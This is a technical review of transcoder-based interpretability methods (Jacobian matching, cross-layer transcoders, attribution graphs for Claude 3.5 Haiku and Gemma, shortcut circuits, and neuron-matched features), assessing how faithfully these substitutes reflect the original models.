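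Olah argues that the Jacobian is also better than the weights for comparing single layers. Reordering the units of a ReLU layer, or doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer computes or its Jacobian. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active unit, formed from that unit's input and output weights. A comparison of Jacobians across many inputs therefore also depends on which units are active together.

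In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues use the same idea to measure faithfulness. They average the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP layer and its replacement over inputs. They note that sparsity limits a transcoder on this measure. With 50 active features, its output can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change in the input, while the original layer may respond to many more.

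### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

If the wrong mechanism produces the wrong Jacobian, one remedy is to penalise the difference during training. Olah calls this Jacobian matching. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing every entry would take an enormous amount of compute for a large layer. Instead, one can multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector v and compare the results. This takes little compute with backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. On average over random vectors, K‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² equals the full penalty, where K is a constant that depends on how v is chosen.

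The example above is small enough to check by hand. At p, the two Jacobians differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the full penalty is 6. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, K is 1 and the difference between the two products is (v₂+v₃, v₁+v₃, v₁+v₂), up to sign. Its squared length is 12 when all three entries of v are equal, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6, which equals the full penalty.

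Adding the penalty removed the datapoint feature from Olah's transcoder and greatly reduced the memorisation score. The features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated, so the penalty did not perfectly restore the original mechanism.

A transcoder can also reduce the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active but have a large effect on the Jacobian. For example, when x₁ is 1, the feature ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 but a slope of 10. The L1 penalty on this activation is tiny, although the feature counts as a full active feature. Olah found that his modified sparsity penalty helped significantly. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

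Matching the original's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the original stores features in superposition. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response from the feature and nine weak ones caused by sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the interference it is supposed to remove.

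This makes Jacobian scores hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of only about 0.3 for a transcoder of a real language model, but nobody knows how much of the mismatch comes from harmless interference and how much from a different mechanism. We can't find out from Olah's experiment, because his original model has separate units for every number and therefore no superposition. He presents the work as preliminary, asks readers to have low confidence in all of it, and doesn't claim that Jacobian matching is the best solution.

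### How much imitating one layer at a time helps

Olah argues that imitating one layer at a time limits divergence. Whether it does depends on how the transcoders are trained. If training rewards only the final output of the whole model, a later transcoder can learn to correct an earlier one's errors.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that this happens. They replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model with transcoders and trained these to match the original's final predictions. In one version, each transcoder received the inputs its layer gets in the original model. In another, its inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the best cases, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 by only 0.18 in the first version and 0.32 in the second.

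Bushnaq and colleagues then gave each set of transcoders the inputs that the other set had been trained on. Transcoders trained on the original's inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, and those trained on inputs with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. Transcoders that imitated their layers faithfully would have done about equally well on both kinds of input, but these had learned to work with the particular inputs they were trained on, including any errors in them.

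Transcoders trained with only one layer replaced at a time were the most robust. Each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on its own, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. This supports Olah's argument, since a transcoder trained alone has no earlier errors to correct. But training one layer at a time does not prevent memorisation. Olah's transcoder imitated a single layer, learning from exact inputs and outputs, and still developed a feature for p.

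## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku and its checks

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that extend transcoders from single layers to whole language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method and test it largely on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

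### A transcoder that spans all layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate set of features for each layer of the original model. The features at layer 3, for example, read the residual stream x₃ at that layer:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃ · x₃)

JumpReLU turns every value below a learned threshold into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because features also write to later layers, with a different decoder vector for each, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer 3 adds up contributions from three layers:

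ŷ₃ = D₁₃ · a₁ + D₂₃ · a₂ + D₃₃ · a₃

Training fits all the layers together. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the first summed over layers and the second over all features:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

Here a is a feature's activation, and d is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. Without the factor ‖d‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c sets how soon it levels off.

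The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. A single CLT feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, which shortens explanations but may skip steps that the original model takes.

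### Running the replacement model unaided

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with their largest CLT and found that the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they chose prompts on which the original predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The mismatches arise partly because each layer now receives activations that contain the errors of earlier layers.

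Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured how such errors build up in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Their CLTs explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. They replaced more and more of the 12 layers, working back from the last one, and measured accuracy on two sets of images:

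| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 68.90% |

Replacing the last five layers did not reduce accuracy, but replacing all twelve lowered it by more than 10 percentage points on both datasets. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the altered model gives the same answers as the original. With five layers replaced, accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100, so the two models must have classified some images differently.

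The errors did not build up when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs only at the token whose final vector CLIP uses for classification. Accuracy was 61.74% and 80.86% even with all twelve layers replaced. The other tokens, which represent image patches, still went through the original MLPs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that CLTs in a four-layer language model depended on the particular inputs they were trained on, as per-layer transcoders did. The researchers' own method, which splits the original weight matrices into simpler parts instead of training a substitute for each layer, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 on every kind of input tested. The best transcoders raised it less on the inputs they were trained for, but far more on the others.

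Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much closer match than Ameisen and colleagues did. They used per-layer transcoders to build replacement models for four of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, and the replacements' top token matched the original's on 97% to 99% of prompts. But all the prompts came from one memory-management task and stopped partway through a fixed output format, where the next token is probably often easy to predict. In describing the test, they also do not say whether the replacement models included error terms, which can produce perfect agreement on their own.

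### An exact match by construction

The local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues build for a single prompt, takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term to the CLT's reconstruction of each MLP output y:

corrected output = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

The term in brackets is a constant, with one value for each layer and token.

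The two models must produce the same output on this prompt. Both start from the same token vectors. The first attention layer uses the original's attention pattern, so its output is the same in both, and the error term makes the first MLP output the same too. The second layer therefore receives identical inputs, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, through to the final prediction. The match does not depend on the quality of the CLT, because the error terms would supply every MLP output even if its features never activated.

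Good and bad replacements differ in how they respond to a change. Suppose a layer computes x², and x is 3 on the prompt:

| Replacement for x² | Output at 3 | Error term | Corrected output at 3 | Corrected output at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2x | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 3x | 9 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 6x − 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

The original outputs 16 at x = 4, so all four are wrong there, by very different amounts. A replacement can also have a small error term and still respond differently from the original. For example, 3x needs no correction at x = 3, but its output changes only half as fast as the original's when x changes slightly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the replacement and the original respond to perturbations.

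### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces an output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the error terms and the likely output tokens. As with single-layer transcoders, an edge's strength is the source node's activation times a weight.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature has a linear direct effect on the input to later features. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its input before JumpReLU, apart from a constant. An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

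Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both first rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to more influential nodes.

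On one example prompt, the CLT with 10 million features produced a graph with a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. More recent CLTs for other models have similar or higher scores. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 and 0.902 on 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, gives about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

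Both scores describe only the local replacement model, so high scores are not evidence of faithfulness. A replacement like 3x in the table above adds no error node and would score perfectly. The scores can also get worse as the replacement's outputs get closer to the original's. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to make the full replacement model's predictions match the original's more closely. The KL divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch between the scores and the closeness of the outputs when they built replacement models from the original's own neurons.

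### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts that bypass part of this chain, which suggests that Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and a more direct association.

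Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in Haiku itself. To inhibit a group of features, they set each feature's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value and calculated how this would change the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers. They then held the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values, kept the attention patterns as they were without the intervention, and let Haiku compute the later layers.

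When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features about the same. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

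The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step, Texas. They built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed larger activations.

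The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of a state to choose a capital. If the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not produce the matching capital. But the experiment does not show how much the Texas step contributes without intervention, because a strong enough injection could override a memorised link that normally contributes most to the answer.

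Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B. On a reworded version of the prompt, Texas features activated first and then features for saying "Austin", and there were again shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. This makes it less likely that the two-step path is an artifact of one CLT. However, both graphs come from sparse imitations of MLP layers, and these imitations could share the same faults.

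### How closely the original's responses match

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that did not depend on picking an interesting mechanism. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much this changed the original model's output. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the effect better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

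The researchers used the same prompts to test how features influence each other. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second in the original model. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. They ignored the direction of each effect, so this figure does not measure how often the graph correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because an intervention fixes the MLP outputs over several layers and its direct effects there must match the graph.

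The most demanding test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both models and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with that cosine similarity would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the changes were probably about the same size and differed mostly in direction.

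The match between the local replacement model and the original weakened quickly over later layers. The direction of the changes drifted gradually, but their sizes could become drastically wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed, while the original recalculates them after each change. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the problem is not specific to CLTs. Both models had fixed attention patterns, so these figures exclude errors from changes in attention.

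Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Its graph for this prompt contains one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for the last digit, which combines features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98. It kept the tens digit and gave the last digit of 9+9, as if the 9 had replaced the 6. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The separate paths therefore seem to be real, but the graph does not reliably predict the exact answer when one of them changes.

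### When the graphs explain little

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small part of what Haiku does. The high success rate of the interventions in the case studies is therefore not an estimate of how often a new graph would be right.

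Attention is a common reason circuit tracing fails. Fixing the attention patterns makes the graph linear, but the graph then omits why the model attended where it did, which is the most interesting step in the following two examples. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows Haiku copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct.

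Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. They could not trace what had led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The CLT probably reconstructs such text badly because the text is so unusual. This makes the method weakest on some of the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

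Graphs can also omit features whose inactivity matters. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about a familiar person requires knowing why the declining features are off, but by default a graph includes only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown names.

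Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Earlier work found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. Such a table can give the right answer for every sum without showing a simpler structure that connects the sums.

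### How independent the test is of the substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. They compare this to biologists drawing conclusions about one organism from experiments on another. They also say a CLT counts as faithful when its outputs match the original's, but this overlooks the perturbation tests.

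Šekrst and Geld also give the main reply to their objection. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers changed Haiku's own activations, and Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had badly misrepresented how Haiku computes the answer, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. They conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

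The reply works better for some parts of the graph than for others. After an intervention, the original model computes everything beyond the affected layers, so its output can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the output as the most important evidence. Direct effects within the affected layers can't contradict the graph, because the researchers calculate them from the same decoder and encoder vectors that determine its edges.

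Intervening on a feature also provides little evidence about how the original model computed what the feature represents. For example, Olah's memorising transcoder has one feature for the repeated input where the original has three units. If a researcher subtracts that feature's output, (1, 1, 1), from the original's output, later layers receive zeros instead of the three ones and respond just as the transcoder predicts. The test succeeds even though the original has no such feature, because the feature gives the correct output but computes it differently from the original. Detecting this error would require changing the layer's input.

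The researchers' choices also make a graph easier to confirm. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push activations well beyond their normal range to change the output. They suggest that features capture only part of the mechanism they belong to, which would explain why switching them off isn't enough. But pushing activations that far can also create effects that play no part in the normal computation. However, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

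For the Dallas prompt, the evidence is therefore stronger for the second step than for the first. The swap to Sacramento tests how Haiku gets from a state to its capital, and the result is an output that the transcoder did not compute. The evidence that Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas as the graph shows comes mainly from the weakening of the Texas features, which researchers can measure only with the transcoder's own encoder.

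## Cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt includes an intermediate step, Texas. But a CLT can miss a step that the original model takes, because its features can write directly to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on a small network whose steps they knew, and the CLT skipped one of them. They argue that the usual training objective encourages CLTs to skip steps, and they looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

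### A network with two steps

Lange and colleagues set the network's weights by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
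- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neurons e and f detect the two ways in which a and b can differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The table traces one true and one false input:

| (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both pairs differ, so the second layer computes 2 − 1 = 1. In the second row, only a and b differ, so it computes 1 − 1 = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition doesn't affect the results.

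### A lookup table instead of a second step

Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h and activated only on the four inputs whose answer is true, so it had learned the network's real second step.

The CLT had 32 features in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it activated none of its second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the correct values of e, f, g and h to the first layer's output and the correct value of i to the second layer's output.

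Only eight of the first-layer features ever activated, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four true inputs and set all the outputs directly. Each of the other four detected that one of the pairs did not differ and canceled the matching outputs. One feature was active on a true input, and two or three on a false one.

Lange and colleagues point out that the four features for true inputs would be enough to compute the answer in a single layer. One way to do this is:

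i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term equals 1 on one of the true inputs and 0 on the other fifteen. The formula is correct, but the network does not compute i this way.

Unusual inputs are a poor way to expose this shortcut, because the formula agrees with the network whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two do differ at (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the formula outputs 0. An intervention can show the difference on an ordinary input such as (1, −1, −1, 1). Setting e to 0 after the first layer changes the network's output from 1 to 0, but the formula's output stays at 1 because it never uses e.

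### One feature built up over layers, or two steps

Researchers sometimes want to skip layers, because several layers may each add part of the same feature, as if they were one large MLP. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as an example. The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces with features at layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output is 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

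However, the shorter graph also leaves out an interaction between two concepts. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues propose two ways to tell these cases apart. The first is to compare the directions in which the two layers write. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the earlier layer is computing a separate intermediate feature. In their network, e and i have separate directions, so the second layer is not just strengthening what the first wrote.

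The second is to ablate the connection between the layers, so that the later layer does not receive the earlier layer's output. The feature should survive if each layer computes its share independently, but the computation should fail if the later layer needs the earlier result. In the toy network, removing e, f, g and h from the second layer's input gives i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 on every input, so the network never outputs "true". Ablating a single neuron is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because it can matter in both.

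The Copenhagen chain shows why researchers may need both tests. If a later layer reads the Copenhagen feature and writes more of it, cutting the connection weakens the feature even though the later layer adds no new concept. Comparing directions would show that both layers write the same feature.

### Why training can favour the shortcut

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. Using a separate feature for each layer would give N vectors with a total length of N. For nine layers, the length is 3 with one shared feature and 9 with separate features.

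The tanh in the penalty increases the gap. If c times the activation is 1, one feature that writes to nine layers has a penalty of tanh(3), or about 0.995. Nine features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. Once a feature is active, making it write to more layers therefore adds very little to the penalty.

Some CLTs have no such penalty and limit only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors aren't penalized. *Cross-Layer TopK* even favors features that also write to later layers. For each token, it ranks the features of all layers together by activation times the length of the joined decoder vector, and keeps those with the highest scores. A feature that writes equally to 36 layers therefore scores six times as high as one with the same activation that writes to only one.

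A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active on each input, so a large lookup table incurs little penalty if only a few entries are active at once. The table's size can still become a problem. With ten pairs instead of two, the hand-built design would need 21 neurons, while a table with one entry for each true input would need 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be impractical for larger problems, which would force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

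The toy experiment is also weak evidence that skipping steps reduces the number of active features. The CLT stopped using second-layer features only under enough sparsity pressure, as the argument predicts. But the CLT and the per-layer transcoders that Lange and colleagues examined in detail both had about two active features per input, so the shortcut did not reduce that number.

### Early layers in language models

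If shortcuts are common in language models, a CLT should have more active features in early layers and fewer in late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens. Both had 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders together on the sum of their losses.

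The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout, so the imbalance probably does not come from the activations themselves. But the imbalance is not direct evidence of skipped steps, because a CLT that correctly merged chains of repeated features would also have fewer active features in later layers.

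*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a less extreme pattern in a later CLT for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT has a budget of 360 active features per token across the model's 36 layers, and their distribution is learned during training. Layer 3 gets 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer gets only 0.90. The paper connects the high number in early layers to Lange and colleagues' argument. But the number peaks in the middle of the model, at 14.36 in layer 16. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of active features in a layer has a correlation of 0.85 with how hard that layer is to reconstruct when all layers have equal budgets. A JumpReLU version also peaked at layer 16. The ease of adding decoder vectors seems to affect the distribution without pushing most features into the first layer.

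Lange and colleagues next asked which layers contribute most to the output in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely token from features in the first layer, then the first two, and so on. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers included when they used per-layer transcoders, but with a cross-layer transcoder nearly all of it came from the first two of the model's 26 layers.

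Part of this difference comes from how the graphs assign credit. An edge from a CLT feature includes the effects of everything it writes to later layers. If an early feature correctly represents something that many layers repeat, the graph credits all of it to the early layer, whereas per-layer transcoders spread the credit across those layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different teams, so other differences in training could have contributed. Still, when almost all the credit goes to two layers, the graph can't show many intermediate steps.

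Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much CLT features write to later layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that did not resemble a single neuron generally put more than 80% of their squared decoder length into layers after their own. A feature in the first of 26 layers would reach 96% just by writing equally to every layer, so a figure above 80% is unsurprising. CLTs do make heavy use of their connections to later layers, but the measurement doesn't show whether those connections skip intermediate steps.

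CLT graphs do not always depend on the first layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a CLT to GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Researchers already knew of neurons in the model that favour years after the starting year. The most influential CLT features were often in later layers, and the one that contributed most to the answer "18" was in layer 8 of 12.

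But these features did not match the known neurons. One promoted much the same years whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders represent computation, so it may not be specific to CLTs.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

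The MIT licence, which appears in a great deal of software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and reached opposite conclusions about how much of it is memorised.

The per-layer transcoders had two important groups of features in late layers. One group promoted forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other activated on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they favoured "sell". On this account, Gemma's prediction combines general grammatical patterns with a smaller contribution from the memorised licence.

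The CLT graph also had a feature for saying "sell", and another that activated on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which responded to particular tokens or were active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in it to the features for present-tense verbs. The CLT graph suggests that Gemma recognises the licence and looks up the next word, and makes little use of general grammar.

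Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features were specific to the licence. The features activated at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting the features to moderately negative values made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a made-up licence also moved Gemma's predictions towards words ending in "-ing", such as "publishing" and "printing".

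These tests are good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's output on texts it has not memorised. The features' label may be too broad, since they were inactive on nine of the 20 lists. As in the Dallas experiment, the intervention shows more about the features' effect than about how Gemma computes them.

Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT's graph for the licence example could be correct. Gemma may look up the next word directly, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added steps that do not exist. Per-layer transcoders can get a mechanism wrong, as in the absolute-value example. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so comparing the two graphs cannot settle the question. Cutting the connections between the relevant layers of Gemma would test it more directly.

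One reader objected that the licence example might only show that this CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that such omissions are systematic because the sparsity penalty encourages them, and that the team was working on more case studies. Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest to reproduce. That finding is a reason to be cautious about the CLT's account of the licence in particular.

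### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training but had not systematically tested any of them. They consider the most promising change to be measuring the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately, then adding the lengths. Writing equally to nine layers would then count as 9 instead of 3.

A reader who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be one reason, because it caps the penalty for a single feature at 1. In the earlier example, the change raises that penalty only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, while the total penalty for nine separate features is still about 6.9. A smaller value of c would make the change matter more, but the reader found c became harder to set because decoder lengths varied more. The reader suggested penalising decoder lengths with a separate term.

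Another option is to let features write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. For a model with 80 layers, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Lindsey and colleagues had already listed such limits as an open question, mainly because of the compute required. A limit would prevent long jumps, but a feature could still skip steps within its range. For example, it would not remove the CLT's shortcut in the toy network, which reaches only the next layer.

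Lange and colleagues also consider penalising large differences between layers in the number of active features. This could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do very little. Alternatively, training could reward features whose activations track those of the original neurons, so that matching the layers' outputs alone would no longer be enough.

Shortcuts can raise the replacement score, so a higher score would not show that any of these changes works. A shorter path has fewer places where errors can enter. If each step loses 10% of its input to error nodes, a path of two steps keeps 81% and a path of four keeps 66%. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally have higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. Some of that advantage could come from skipping steps that the original model takes.

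## Which transcoder features match neurons in the original

Per-layer transcoders can memorise inputs and cross-layer transcoders can skip steps, and neither fault shows in their outputs. To find which parts of a transcoder do reflect the original network, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared its features with the neurons of the layer it imitates. Many features were near-copies of single neurons, and these accounted for almost all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Researchers might therefore do better to study the neurons directly, without a transcoder.

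### Matching a feature to a neuron

The models in the study have gated MLP layers, which are now standard. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = σ(w_gate · x) · (w_up · x)

σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the positive and negative cases as separate units. At strong activations, the positive unit responds mainly along the direction w_up + w_gate, and the negative unit along w_up − w_gate.

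A neuron feature is a transcoder feature that matches one neuron in both input and output. Its encoder must have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with one of the neuron's two input directions, and its decoder must pass the same threshold with the neuron's output vector. In most transcoders, the features that meet both conditions form a visibly separate cluster, so the exact threshold matters little.

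The copies are not exact. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron. The neuron's activation still predicts well when the feature will be active, with a median AUC of 0.977. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

### How common the copies are

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives some of their results at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second halves of each model's layers:

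| Model | Share of features, late layers | Share of activations, early layers | Share of activations, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

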